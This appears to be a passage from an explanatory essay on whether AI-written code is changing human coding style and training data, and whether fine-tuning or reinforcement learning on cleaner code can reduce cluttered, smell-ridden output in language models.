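Human code is getting harder to use as a comparison, because human style may be changing too. *code_transformed* (2025) found that single-letter variable names, which most language models avoid, were becoming rarer on GitHub. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found longer names in new projects with signs of AI use than in those without. Both results are correlations, and longer names may well be an improvement. If people are copying the models' style, removing every AI-written file would not remove that style.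 Code from before about 2022 is the safest comparison, although it contains no examples for newer libraries.

### Can later training undo a cluttered style?

Garrett Baker worries in the LessWrong thread that future models will absorb the cluttered style, and the two blog posts raise the same concern. The techtrenches.dev post also claims that instructions can't outweigh millions of bad examples in the training data. In SlopCodeBench, models told to avoid clutter wrote less of it, which is evidence against that claim.

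Further training can more permanently change the style a model learned in pretraining. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) removed code smells from a well-known set of Python functions and found that models fine-tuned on the cleaned set produced fewer smells, while fine-tuning on the original set made them produce more. So the later training data has to be cleaner than the earlier data to improve that style. The reinforcement-learning experiments of Yao and colleagues and of Kadam also reduced analyzer faults in already pretrained models.

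All of these results depend on a signal that penalizes the fault in question. If developers reward only working code in later training, nothing penalizes the clutter a model learned in pretraining, and Baker's prediction could come true even if they make no new mistakes. Analyzers detect only some kinds of clutter, and selection can't restore clean code that a model has stopped writing altogether.

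The newest models don't yet show a general decline. Kadam found that the stronger models available in October 2026 had fewer maintainability faults, even though some had trained on data from as late as June 2026. They might have been better still without the AI-written code, or better training may have hidden its effect.
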